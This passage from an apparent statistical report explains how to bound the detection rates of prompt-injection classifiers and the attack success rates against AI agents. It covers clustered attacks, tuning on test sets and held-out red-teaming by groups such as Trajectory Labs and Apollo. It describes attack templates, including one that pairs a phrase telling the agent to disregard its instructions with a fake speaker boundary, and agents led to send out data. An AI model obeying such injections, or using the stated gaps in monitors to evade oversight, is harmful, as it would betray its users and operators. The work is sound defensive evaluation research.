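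If each of the ten bounds has a 5% chance of being too high, and the categories are independent, the chance that at least one is too high is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% error equally among the bounds, so each category gets 0.5% and its bound falls to 0.005^(1/30), or 83.8%. All ten bounds then hold at once with 95% confidence.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give the test set sizes needed for ten such bounds when the classifier misses no attacks. Each category needs 51 attacks to support a detection rate of at least 90%, 104 for 95% and 528 for 99%. Supporting 99% in all ten categories therefore takes 5,280 attacks. Ten uncorrected tests would need 2,990, so splitting the error accounts for less than half of the total.

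Some calculations need the correction because they combine several bounds. *Empirical Auditing of Edge-Private Graph Generators* (Fatima, Limnios and colleagues, 2026) measures how much private information leaks from synthetic network data. It divides a lower bound on a detection rate by an upper bound on a false-positive rate. Both bounds must hold at the same time, so the paper splits the permitted error between them.

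A claim about the weakest category alone does not need the correction. The team can report only the lowest of the ten uncorrected bounds, as a lower bound on the lowest recall in any category. That figure can be too high only if the weakest category's own bound is too high, which happens in at most 5% of tests. After ten scores of 30 out of 30, the team can claim at least 90.5% recall in every category, provided that it chose this form of claim beforehand. To report a separate figure for each category and have them all hold, it needs the corrected bounds.

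### Sampling from a finite list

Sometimes the population is a list. A company may have collected 1,000 known injections and have time to run only some of them through a slow agent. If it draws a random sample without repeats, each draw changes what is left, and the binomial formula no longer applies exactly. Suppose the classifier would miss M of the N attacks on the list. The chance that a sample of n contains none of those M is

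C(N − M, n) / C(N, n).

If the test attacks are drawn without replacement from a finite pool, the hypergeometric distribution gives the chance of a perfect score when the classifier would miss M of the attacks in the pool. After a perfect score, the upper bound on M is the largest value for which this chance is still at least 5%.

To support 99% recall on a list of 1,000 attacks, the company has to rule out 11 or more misses. A sample of 238 is enough if the classifier catches them all. The required sample is 158 for a list of 300 and 291 for a list of 10,000, and it approaches 299 as the list grows. If the company runs the whole list, no sampling uncertainty remains.

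The binomial bound is still safe after a perfect score, because sampling without repeats is at least as likely to find a miss as sampling with repeats. Hampton and colleagues use the binomial model when the sample is a small share of the population, for example under 10%. The hypergeometric calculation requires far fewer tests than the binomial only when the sample covers a substantial part of the list.

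Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove a limit on how many more attacks a tester can save by using each result to choose the next attack. The limit applies to any procedure that stays valid wherever on the list the misses lie. To rule out m or more misses, a procedure that reliably passes a flawless classifier must check a number of items proportional to N/m. By their theorem, the minimum for the list of 1,000 is about 86 attacks on average, compared with 238 for the simple random sample.

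### Test sets in current use

Recent test sets range from a few dozen attacks to several thousand. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) evaluates his own open-source injection detector on several of them, including 200 attack templates from a 2024 USENIX Security paper; InjecAgent, a benchmark of injections against tool-using agents; and the injection probes in NVIDIA's vulnerability scanner Garak. The table also includes the test sets of Shaw, Biswas and Anthropic described earlier. The last column shows the detection rate a perfect score would support if every attack were an independent draw.

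| Test set | Attacks | Lower bound if all caught |
|---|---|---|
| Munirathinam, attacks adapted to the detector | 20 | 86.1% |
| Munirathinam, held-out business documents | 30 | 90.5% |
| Shaw, attack scenarios | 43 | 93.3% |
| Anthropic, real overeager actions | 52 | 94.4% |
| USENIX Security attack templates | 200 | 98.5% |
| Biswas, injections in documents | 210 | 98.6% |
| Anthropic, synthetic attempts to send data out | 1,000 | 99.70% |
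| InjecAgent | 2,108 | 99.86% |
| Garak injection probes | 5,968 | 99.95% |

Four of the nine sets are too small to support 95% recall even with a perfect score, and six are too small to support 99%. Only Garak's probes exceed the 2,995 attacks needed for 99.9%.

In Munirathinam's evaluation, scores were much lower on the large sets. His detector's pattern-matching rules alone caught 64.0% of the USENIX templates, 55.2% of the Garak probes and 85.2% of the InjecAgent cases. The full detector's perfect score came from the smallest set, the 20 adapted attacks. A combination of three methods caught 22 of the 30 held-out documents, a recall of 73.3% with an exact lower bound of 57.0%.

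A published total can also overstate the number of attacks. PromptSentinel-X, a classifier that Munirathinam cites for its 98.49% accuracy, was tested on 465 records. Some of those records must be safe, since its developers also report a false-positive rate. If half were attacks, even perfect recall would support a lower bound of only 98.7% on the detection rate. In the larger sets, many attacks could be variants of the same few payloads, so the totals may overstate the number of distinct attacks.

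## When do repeated attacks count as one?

The number of attacks in a test overstates the evidence if the result of one attack predicts the result of another. The binomial formula is correct only if the attacks are drawn independently from the attack population. Suppose a classifier has a true recall of 80%, and a tester builds 20 attacks by pasting each of two payloads into ten emails. If the classifier reacts only to the payload, it catches all ten copies of a payload or misses all ten. Its chance of a perfect score is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, compared with about 1% for 20 independent attacks. After a perfect score, the exact formula for 20 attacks gives a 95% lower bound of 86.1%, which is above the true recall. The bound is therefore too high in 64% of such tests, although a 95% bound should be too high in at most 5%. With a sample size of two, one for each payload, the formula gives a valid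 lower bound of 0.05^(1/2), or 22.4%.

Statisticians call a group of trials with linked outcomes a cluster. A tester can count each cluster as a single trial or work out how much information the repeats add.

### How test sets produce clusters

Running one scenario many times produces a cluster of results, and how much information the reruns add depends on how random the system is. A typical text classifier gives the same text the same score every time, so a rerun adds none. An agent's output is usually partly random, so it may follow an injection on one run and ignore it on the next, and rerunning it does add some information.

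Copying one payload into many contexts also produces a cluster. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) ran a monitor on 3,181 malicious tool calls, and it flagged all of them. The exact formula would give a lower bound of 99.91%, but they declined to give any interval because all the calls carried the same payload and were not independent trials. The test sampled only one payload, and the exact lower bound for one catch out of one is 5%. The 3,181 calls test only whether the monitor keeps flagging this payload when the conversation around it changes.

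Attacks generated from one template are harder to recognize as a cluster because their texts differ. In *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes*, Metere (2026) tested his own security layer for agents on 10,000 template-generated attacks in each of four categories, and it caught them all. If the attacks were independent draws from what attackers send, the lower bound on the detection rate in each category would be 99.97%. But in one category, every attack combines a phrase telling the agent to disregard its instructions with a marker that imitates the boundary between speakers. The template has about 58,000 variants, and the detector looks for exactly those two features, so changing the words around them doesn't test anything new.

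Metere describes the result only as coverage of the detector's "design distribution", meaning the patterns its rules already list, and says that it does not show how the detector generalizes. The error bound of about 0.04% that he calculates from the 10,000 samples is for false positives. To test generalization, he had ten language models write attacks. Depending on the category, only four to six of the models wrote at least ten usable ones, and the detector caught all of those too. Attacks that one model writes from one brief may also resemble each other, so even this test may have fewer independent units than attacks.

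### 720 attempts, 72 scenarios

Anthropic's August 2026 evaluation of Claude Code's auto mode shows how much the choice of unit matters. Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to run 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each against every model. Anthropic had no access to the scenarios. An attack succeeded if it led the agent to do something irreversible and harmful, such as sending out sensitive data or committing financial fraud. In auto mode, none of the 720 attempts against each of Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 succeeded.

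Trajectory Labs used attacks optimized against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not among those it reported on. The attack population is therefore narrow, since an attacker who works directly on Opus 5 may find injections that an attacker working on Opus 4.7 would not. Trajectory Labs also connected the agents to a browser through its own software, which lacked the safeguards in the companies' browser extensions.

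With no successes in 720 independent attempts, the upper bound on the attack success rate would be 1 − 0.05^(1/720), or 0.42%. With no successes in 72 independent scenarios, it is 1 − 0.05^(1/72), or 4.1%. Both figures are correct, but the first bounds the success rate per attempt and the second bounds the rate per scenario.

The 0.42% bound applies to these 72 scenarios. If Trajectory Labs ran the same list many more times, the average success rate would be at most 0.42%, with 95% confidence, provided each run starts afresh. This holds even if some scenarios are more vulnerable than others. For a given average, 720 straight failures are most likely when all scenarios are equally vulnerable, so the binomial formula assumes the least favorable case. In NIST's terms for benchmarks, the bound describes performance on a fixed set of questions.

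If the 72 scenarios are a random sample, the 4.1% applies to the population they came from. Strictly, it bounds the share of scenarios in which at least one of ten attempts would succeed. The average success rate per attempt cannot exceed that share, so the 4.1% bounds it too, even if the ten runs are correlated. A buyer worried about injections that nobody has written yet needs this figure.

The reruns still helped, because they can reveal attacks that work only occasionally. A scenario is vulnerable here if its attack works at least 10% of the time. Ten runs have at least a 65% chance of exposing such a scenario, because the chance of ten failures is at most 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. Since at most 4.1% of scenarios would show a success within ten runs, at most 4.1% / 0.65, or 6.3%, are vulnerable. If Trajectory Labs had run each scenario only once, that limit would have been 4.1% / 0.10, or 41%. Reruns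 cannot show what would happen with a scenario outside the set.

Pooling the three models' 2,160 attempts to get a bound of 0.14% would also be wrong, because all three models faced the same 72 scenarios.

Neither bound applies to recall. The average success rate of 0.09% without auto mode's safeguards corresponds to two successes in 2,160 attempts, if it covers the same three models. Even if auto mode's classifiers had been tested on two such attacks and stopped both, the lower bound on their recall would be only 22.4%. The results for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, are better evidence of a safeguard's value. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time when Codex had full access and 5.83% in its Auto-review mode. With 720 attempts in each mode, those rates correspond to 137 and 42 successes, so the review prevented roughly 69% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

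Clustering also affects the comparison between the two products. The 42 successful attacks on Codex could come from 42 different scenarios or from as few as five. If they came from 42, Claude Code did better in 42 scenarios and worse in none, which luck could hardly explain. If they came from five, it did better in only those five. When two products that are equally vulnerable across the population differ in five scenarios, all five favor the same product about one time in 16. The overall rates that Anthropic published fit either case.

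Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about agent security, responded to the results by asking for "more independent confirmation". He described an attack in which the agent follows a software package's instructions and runs a malicious setup command, and he doubted that any version of auto mode could stop it. Rerunning the 72 scenarios more times would not settle that doubt unless one of them already contains such an attack.

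### The design effect

The evidence from 720 linked attempts is equivalent to at least 72 and at most 720 independent trials. This equivalent number is called the effective sample size, and it depends on ρ (rho), the correlation between two runs of the same scenario. When successes are rare, ρ is roughly the chance that an attack that has worked once would work again on a rerun. If ρ is 0, the result of one run doesn't help predict the next, and if ρ is 1, every rerun gives the same result as the first.

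The formula follows from the variance of a count. Score each run 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and let σ² be the variance of a single score. If a scenario has m independent runs, the variance of its total is mσ². If the runs are correlated, each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of runs adds a further ρσ²:

variance of the total = mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The term in brackets is the design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates the variance. Dividing the number of trials n by this factor gives

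effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

In the Trajectory Labs evaluation, n is 720 and m is 10. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5, or 5.5, and the effective sample size is 720 / 5.5, or about 131. The upper bound on the attack success rate is then 1 − 0.05^(1/131), or 2.3%.

| Assumed ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | Upper bound on attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
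| 0 | 1 | 720 | 0.42% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 379 | 0.79% |
| 0.25 | 3.25 | 222 | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 131 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 10 | 72 | 4.1% |

Even a weak correlation matters. At a ρ of 0.1, the 720 attempts lose almost half their value.

Putting an effective sample size into the exact formula is an approximation, because the design effect corrects only the variance. When the test records no successes and successes are rare, the approximation is conservative. Suppose attacks work half the time in a few scenarios and never in the others, which makes ρ close to 0.5. Ten runs of a vulnerable scenario would almost certainly include a success, so at most 4.1% of scenarios can be vulnerable. The average success rate is then at most half of that, about 2.0%, which is slightly below the 2.3% in the table.

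A team can also use the design effect to decide whether to add scenarios or rerun existing ones. As the number of runs per scenario grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of scenarios divided by ρ. With 72 scenarios and a ρ of 0.5, that limit is 144, so going from ten runs per scenario to unlimited runs would lower the bound only from 2.3% to 2.1%. Doubling the number of scenarios and keeping ten runs of each would lower it to 1.1%. Running 720 different scenarios once each would lower it to 0.42% with the same number of attempts as the original 72 scenarios run ten times, if the 720 scenarios are independent.

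### Why a perfect score cannot reveal the correlation

A tester estimates ρ from how often successes fall in the same scenarios, so the estimate would be higher if Codex's 42 successes came from five scenarios than if they came from 42. When there are 720 failures and no successes, every value of ρ from 0 to 1 fits equally well, because a success rate close enough to zero would produce that result whatever the correlation. The same problem arises when a classifier catches every attack. In both cases, the analyst has to assume a value for ρ or count clusters instead of individual attacks.

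Other tests show at least that zero is an unsafe assumption. VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface with extended thinking and no safeguards. A single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. If attempts were independent, 98% would have succeeded by the 20th. Evidently attacks succeeded quickly against some targets and failed 200 times against others.

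The same thing happens on a smaller scale with a more resistant model. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reports that attacks on Opus 5 in a benchmark of indirect injections succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% within 15. If the attempts were independent, the 15-attempt rate would be about 3.0%. Rounding doesn't explain the difference, since even 0.15%, the lowest rate that rounds to 0.2%, would give 2.2%.

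Two success rates like these don't determine ρ. The Opus 4.6 figures would fit if attacks worked about 23% of the time on 78.6% of the targets and never on the rest, which makes ρ about 0.06. They would also fit if success rates varied smoothly among targets according to a beta distribution, which makes ρ about 0.38. Applied to the Trajectory Labs evaluation, these two values would give bounds of 0.6% and 1.8%. Both values come from a different model facing different attacks, so there is little reason to think either is right for this evaluation. An analyst who assumes a value of ρ can also report the bound for several others, so that readers can see how much the bound depends on the assumption.

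### Counting clusters

Counting clusters is equivalent to setting ρ to 1. The resulting bound holds however the runs within a scenario are linked, as long as the scenarios are independent of each other. Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, applies this rule throughout. In memory poisoning, an attacker gets a malicious instruction into an agent's stored memory, and the agent acts on it in a later session. Leong asked whether the tool log of every successful attack shows the agent retrieving something from memory before it sends data out. He counted the successful attacks that lacked this pattern, so his bounds are for the rate of these exceptions, not the attack success rate.

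In one experiment with GPT-4.1, Leong found no exceptions in 28 successful attacks, which came from only 14 scenario configurations. The upper limit of the two-sided 95% Wilson interval is 12.1% if every attack is counted and 21.5% if each configuration is counted once. (The exact one-sided bounds are 10.1% and 19.3%.) Leong uses the 21.5% limit because the trace is nearly deterministic within a configuration, so a second attack from the same configuration is almost certain to give the same result as the first.

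The choice of unit changed the paper's conclusions. Leong had set a target in advance of showing that the exception rate was no more than 10%. Two later experiments, in which the agent shared documents instead of sending emails, had no exceptions in 50 and 62 successful attacks. Counting each attack separately gives upper limits of 7.1% and 5.8%, which meet the target. The attacks came from only 28 and 33 configurations, however, and counting those gives limits of 12.1% and 10.4%, which exceed it. Earlier drafts had counted attacks in some experiments and configurations in others. Once Leong applied one rule to all of them, he withdrew every claim to have met the target. An experiment without exceptions needs 35 configurations to meet the target with Wilson intervals, or 29 with the exact one-sided bound.

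Combining experiments can count the same configuration more than once. The two document-sharing experiments used the same grid of configurations, so together they contain 35 distinct ones, not 61. The combined limit is 9.9%, just inside the target, but Leong does not count this as meeting the target because he had set it for each experiment separately. His eight non-overlapping experiments had no exceptions in 289 successful attacks. Adding up the clusters in each experiment gives 135, but only 87 configurations are distinct.

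Testers can also miscount clusters if they rely on labels. In another part of the study, Leong built 36 scenarios by varying several settings, but later found that one setting never reached the code that wrote the malicious text, so the scenarios contained only 12 different texts. After the correction, a group of 141 successful attacks, all with the same result, came from nine clusters. The upper limit on the rate of the opposite result was 2.7% when counting attacks and 29.9% when counting clusters. A tester could have found the duplication by comparing the texts, but not by counting scenario numbers.

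Clusters of different sizes need a further correction if the analyst wants the average over trials. Leong uses a formula from the statistician Leslie Kish, which at a ρ of 1 gives

effective sample size = (sum of cluster sizes)² / (sum of squared cluster sizes).

When clusters are the same size, the effective number of clusters equals the actual number. If a tester runs three scenarios ten times each and a fourth 70 times, the effective number is only 100² / 5,200, or 1.9, because the fourth scenario accounts for 70 of the 100 runs. For Leong's 35 combined configurations, the correction raises the limit from 9.9% to 10.6%, so even the combined result misses the target.

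When a test records some failures, an analyst can also estimate the effect of clustering from the data. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) evaluates a defense on logged runs of the AgentDojo benchmark, which contain 629 attacks across 97 user tasks. The defense checks each tool call against a plan that a language model writes once per task, so a flaw in the plan affects every attack on that task. Shavit therefore computed bootstrap intervals by resampling whole tasks instead of individual runs. On 76 held-out tasks, the full version of the defense had an estimated attack success rate of 3.3%, with an interval from 1.7% to 5.0%. If no attack had succeeded, the interval would have been the single point 0%, as with an ordinary bootstrap.

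The analyst also has to decide how broadly to define a cluster. The 72 scenarios in the Trajectory Labs evaluation may not be fully independent, since they share a target model and may share injection techniques. If they used 20 techniques, and each technique either worked in all its scenarios or failed in all of them, the upper bound on the attack success rate would be 13.9% instead of 4.1%. This is an extreme case, because a technique can work in one task and fail in another. But if a tester publishes only the number of scenarios, readers can't tell how close the test set is to this extreme.

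## What happens when the classifier was tuned on the test set?

Even if the test attacks are independent draws, the exact bound is valid only if the developers fixed the classifier before drawing them. The binomial formula assumes that the classifier catches each test attack with probability p, its recall across the whole attack population. When developers use the test attacks to build or choose the classifier, it tends to catch those attacks more often than new ones, so its detection rate on the test set tends to overstate p.

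In the worst case, a team patches each miss and reruns the test until none remain. Suppose a classifier catches 80 of 100 attacks, and its developers write a rule for each of the 20 it missed. It then catches all 100, for which the exact formula gives a lower bound of 97.0%. That bound is invalid because any classifier reaches 100% after enough patches. If each rule matches only the attack that prompted it, recall on new attacks has hardly changed. The first run still supports a lower bound of 72.3%, but only for the unpatched classifier. Some rules may also stop related attacks, but the team needs new attacks to find out how many do.

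### Setting the threshold on the evaluation data

A developer who has seen the scores can put the threshold just below the lowest-scoring test attack and get a perfect result every time. The lower bound on recall still holds if the developer changes only the threshold and not the model that produces the scores. For each test attack, consider the share of the attack population that scores at least as high. These shares behave like random numbers between 0 and 1, and the recall at the new threshold is the largest of them. The chance that the largest of n such numbers is below p is pⁿ, so the bound is again 0.05^(1/n). Lowering the threshold to get a perfect score does, however, increase false positives.

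A tester who sets the threshold on the test's harmless items can also understate the false-positive rate. Liu compared detectors at a false-positive rate of 1%, but chose each threshold on the same harmless outputs he used for the comparison. He notes that this favors the detectors, since an operator has to choose the threshold in advance. One of his AgentDojo sets has 585 harmless outputs, so a 1% limit allows five false alarms. Even if those outputs were independent, the exact upper bound on the false-positive rate would be 1.8%, so a detector's recall "at 1%" could be its recall at nearly twice that rate.

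The guarantee can fail when a tester looks at many thresholds, sees how many attacks each one misses, and reports the most flattering combination of recall and false positives. Michel, Basu and Kaufmann (2026), in *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks*, face this problem when they audit how much a model reveals about its training data. They fix a list of K thresholds using separate calibration runs, then compute exact bounds for all of them on new runs. Each bound gets an error allowance of α/(2K), because there are K thresholds and two error rates at each. Applied to a classifier that catches k of n attacks at some threshold, their method gives

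lower bound on recall = α/(2K) quantile of Beta(k, n − k + 1).

The team also computes an upper bound on the false-positive rate with the same allowance, and can then choose any threshold on the list after seeing the results. With ten thresholds and 299 catches out of 299, the lower bound on recall is 98.0%, compared with 99.0% for a threshold fixed in advance.

Michel and colleagues also give a method that needs no calibration runs. It subtracts a margin of √(ln(2/α) / (2n)) from the observed recall, which covers every threshold at once. This margin doesn't shrink as recall approaches 100%, so the lower bound after 299 detections out of 299 is only 92.1%. For a classifier with very few misses, a short list of thresholds is the better choice.

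### Reporting the best of many classifiers

Thresholds are a mild case because a lower threshold flags everything that a higher one does. Different classifiers have no such order, so each one the team tries is another chance of a lucky result. A classifier with 95% true recall catches all of 59 attacks with probability 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. If a team tries 20 such classifiers and their results are independent, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is

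1 − (1 − 0.048)²⁰ ≈ 63%.

The team then reports 59 of 59 and a lower bound of just over 95%, which is slightly above the chosen classifier's true recall. The bound should be too high in at most 5% of tests, but here it is too high in 63%.

The union bound corrects this by dividing the permitted error among the candidates, as the Bonferroni correction does among categories. With K candidates, each gets an allowance of α/K. After a perfect score,

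lower bound = (α/K)^(1/n).

For 20 candidates and 59 attacks, the lower bound on recall is 90.3%. To support 95% recall for whichever candidate it selects, the team needs ln(K/α) / (−ln 0.95) attacks, which is 117 for 20 candidates and 194 for 1,000. The number of attacks required grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of K, the number of candidates.

The 63% chance would be lower if the classifiers tended to miss the same attacks. Twenty copies of one classifier would all pass or all fail, so the chance would stay at 4.8%. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) gives such similarity as one reason researchers can reuse a benchmark heavily without much harm. The union bound is valid either way, though it is stricter than necessary when the classifiers are near-copies.

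K has to include every candidate the team might have reported, including those it abandoned. For example, in its March 2026 evaluation of auto mode, Anthropic tried at least three versions of the classifier's input: one with the agent's prose and the tool outputs, one with tool calls alone, and the one it shipped. It compared them on its "overeagerness testset", which appears to be the same 52 real actions behind the published 17% miss rate. It also tuned the first stage on that set to raise recall. If the three-way comparison had been the only choice, the union bound would lower the 71.7% one-sided bound on recall by about three percentage points. The tuning is harder to correct for, because Anthropic doesn't say how many versions it tried or how the results influenced the next version.

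When each version depends on earlier results, K must also count the versions that other results would have led to. If the team learns only whether a version passed, and stops at the first pass, there is only one possible sequence of versions, because each new version follows a failure. In that case, 20 attempts count as 20 candidates. If the team learns the exact score on 59 attacks, there are 60 possible scores, so there are up to 60 possible second versions and 3,600 possible third versions. If the team reads the missed attacks, there are too many possible versions for the correction to be useful.

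Competition organizers face the same problem with public leaderboards. Blum and Hardt, in *The Ladder* (2015), proposed a leaderboard that shows entrants a new score only when it clearly beats their previous best. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness in the Ladder that causes severe overfitting when the sample is small, and many attack sets contain only a few dozen items.

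### Stopping when the score looks good

A team can also get a lucky result from a single unchanged classifier by choosing when to stop testing. Suppose the true recall is exactly 95%, and the team recomputes the exact lower bound after every attack and stops once the bound reaches 95%. That happens after 59 attacks with no misses, 93 with one miss, 124 with two, and so on. The team has a 4.8% chance of stopping at the 59th attack and about a 12% chance of stopping by the 181st. The chance approaches 100% as the number of attacks grows without limit.

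Error spending, described earlier, handles a few planned checks. For checks after every attack, the team needs a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that all hold at once. One way to build it is to compare how well a candidate recall p explains the results with how well other values explain them on average. After k catches in n attacks, the ratio is

R(p) = average of q^k × (1 − q)^(n − k) over all q from 0 to 1, divided by p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k).

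If p is the true recall, this ratio starts at 1, and its expected value after the next attack always equals its current value. By a theorem of the mathematician Jean Ville, the chance that such a ratio ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The tester therefore discards every p for which the ratio reaches 20, and the chance of ever discarding the true recall is at most 5%. When there are no misses, the numerator is 1/(n + 1), which gives

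lower bound = (α/(n + 1))^(1/n).

Under this rule, a team needs 158 catches in a row to support 95% recall, compared with 59 in a test of fixed length. In return, the team can look at the results after every attack and stop whenever it likes. The rule still requires independent attacks and an unchanged classifier, so patching the classifier resets the count to zero.

### Testing on attacks the developers never had

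The simplest remedy is to choose the classifier on one set of attacks and test it on another. If the team freezes the classifier before the test, the ordinary exact formula applies to the new attacks, however the classifier was chosen. With 20 candidates, a team could choose on 59 attacks and test the winner on 59 new ones. The total of 118 is almost the same as the 117 needed with the union bound, and it stays at 118 even if there are 1,000 candidates or the team patches the classifier after every miss on the first set.

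Fatima and colleagues follow this procedure in their audit of synthetic network data. They use 60% of their samples to train the attack and 20% to choose its settings and threshold. They then freeze the attack and evaluate it once on the remaining 20%, with exact one-sided bounds.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, ran a similar exercise on auto mode in a two-week pilot. Its *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes three kinds of tests, including failures planted in real coding sessions and existing benchmarks for monitors. Apollo shared successful attacks and recommendations with Anthropic, which then hardened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work. Apollo retested the classifier on a separate set of attacks that it had not shared with Anthropic.

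On that held-out set, the hardened classifier caught about half of the attacks the original had missed, and missed about 2% of those the original had caught. Anthropic concludes that the hardening generalizes beyond the attacks used to develop it. The result supports this for the kind of attacks Apollo builds, since the same team made both sets.

Anthropic also reports that the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, but this figure pools the shared and held-out attacks, so on its own it would be weak evidence of improvement on the held-out ones. If there were 500 attacks in each group, with 60 misses in each, fixing 50 of the shared misses and nothing else would lower the pooled miss rate from 12% to 7% while leaving the held-out rate at 12%. Only the separate held-out results rule out that explanation. Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026) repeats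 the pooled figure without mentioning that it combines the two sets.

The held-out figures also show that hardening causes some new misses. If a classifier misses a share m of some attack population, the same changes would remove about 0.5m from the miss rate and add about 0.02 × (1 − m). A miss rate of 12% would drop by 6 points from the fixes and rise by 1.8 from the new misses, ending at 7.8%. If the starting rate were below about 3.8%, the new misses would outnumber the fixes. This assumes that the two proportions carry over to other attacks, which nobody has tested.

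Anthropic gives no attack counts, so readers cannot compute an exact interval for any of these results. The two-sided 95% interval would run from 27% to 73% if "about half" meant 10 of 20 earlier misses, and from 40% to 60% if it meant 50 of 100. Anthropic warns that Apollo designed the attacks to find the classifier's weak points, so the 7% does not estimate the miss rate on real traffic.

### An unseen half of a familiar benchmark

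Training on a benchmark is harder for outsiders to spot than patching, because they rarely have access to the training data. PIGuard's developers published theirs, so Liu could check it against BIPIA, a benchmark of injections hidden in emails, tables and code answers. BIPIA divides its attack texts into a training half and a test half. Liu searched PIGuard's training data for the first 80 characters of every BIPIA attack, ignoring spacing and capitalization.

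| Kind of attack | Found from BIPIA's training half | Found from BIPIA's test half |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 65 of 75 | 0 of 75 |
| Code | 6 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

Liu also found 31% of the benchmark's harmless emails there, and 22% of its harmless code samples. The search could find only exact copies, so the true overlap may be larger. By the usual standard, PIGuard's developers did nothing wrong, because they trained on the half meant for training. At a 1% false-positive rate, PIGuard's recall was 97.9% on attacks from both halves and 95.1% on the test half alone, so the unseen attacks were only slightly harder for it.

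Liu calls the 95.1% "an in-distribution score", meaning that the test attacks resemble the training attacks in the ways that matter to the detector. The attacks in BIPIA's two halves come from the same generator and are inserted into the same kinds of emails, tables and code answers. PIGuard had trained on 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, so a test-half attack was a new sentence in a kind of input it had trained on. Testing on the held-out half removes the advantage of having seen the exact attacks, but those attacks still come from BIPIA's population. Even for that population, the 2,435 injected inputs in the test use only 125 attack texts, so an interval that treats the inputs as independent would be too narrow.

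A second part of the audit suggests that the setting mattered more than the attack text. PIGuard's training data also contained 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attack instructions, but as short prompts rather than inside tool outputs. When Liu planted the instructions in tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs with an instruction it had trained on and 55.8% of those with one it had not, so training on the instructions gave it no visible advantage in the new setting. At the same false-positive rate, PIGuard caught only 2.1% of the injections in AgentDojo.

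Buyers can easily misread a score like PIGuard's. Liu cites a 2025 comparison in which Mozilla.ai tested nine open detectors on BIPIA's email and table tasks and concluded that PIGuard detects indirect injections effectively.

### When reuse does little harm

Evidence from image recognition suggests that reusing a test set often does less damage than theory allows. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) studied CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two benchmarks that researchers had tuned against for almost a decade. They built new test sets by repeating the original collection process as closely as they could. Accuracy on the new test sets was 3 to 15 percentage points lower for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points lower for ImageNet.

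The drop had three possible causes: luck in drawing the new images, a difference between the old and new image populations, and tuning to the old test set. Luck could not explain it, because the new ImageNet set had 10,000 images, for which the exact 95% interval is at most about one point either way. To test for tuning, Recht and colleagues compared models from different years. Later models had more opportunity to adapt to the old images, so tuning should have made them lose more accuracy on the new ones. Instead, each point gained on the old test set corresponded to a gain of 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set, and the ranking of the models barely changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder, though they could not exclude a loss from tuning that affected all models equally.

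Later reviews disagree about how far this extends. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) argues that overfitting from reuse was not the main problem with benchmarks. It cites a study of Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, in which rankings on the public test data closely predicted rankings on hidden data. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), which plots public and hidden scores over time, warns that entrants can easily overfit the public leaderboard and shows competitions with large gaps between the two scores. Each score reported on hidden data also reveals a little about that data. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the organizers of the ARC Prize, a reasoning competition, acknowledged a risk of overfitting after reporting about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks.

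The reassuring results mostly concern rankings, but a recall claim depends on the absolute rate. The best CIFAR-10 model still ranked first on the new test set, but its accuracy fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, so its error rate nearly tripled. Tuning was probably not the cause, but a buyer who relied on the old figure would still have been badly misled.

Attack sets are also much smaller than image benchmarks, so picking the classifier with the best test score can inflate measured recall more. Suppose a team tries 1,000 independent classifiers, each with a true recall of 80%. On 10,000 attacks, the best would score about 81%. On 52 attacks, there is a 59% chance that at least one would catch 50 or more, for a score of at least 96%.

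Recht and colleagues suggest another reason why tuning did little harm in their study. Image researchers train their models by similar methods on the same training images, which may limit how closely any model can fit a particular test set. Developers of a security classifier don't have this limit if they can read a missed attack and write a rule that blocks it.

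## How far can detection in use differ from recall on a test set?

Testing a frozen classifier on independent, held-out attacks makes the exact bound valid, but only for the population those attacks came from. The interval accounts only for random variation in which attacks were sampled from that population, so it doesn't bound the detection rate for attacks the tester could never have drawn.

Suppose a share s of the attacks an operator faces come from outside the tested population. Then

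recall in use = (1 − s) × recall on the tested population + s × recall on the other attacks.

If a test supports a recall of at least 99%, but 10% of attacks in use come from outside the population it sampled, recall in use could be as low as 89.1%, because the classifier might miss all of those untested attacks. Testing more attacks from the same population could raise this lower bound to 90% at most. Operators rarely know what share of attacks come from outside that population, so they can't correct for it.

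The formula also assumes that every dangerous item reaches the classifier and that each attacker tries only once. Neither is true of many agents.

### Attacks unlike the tested ones

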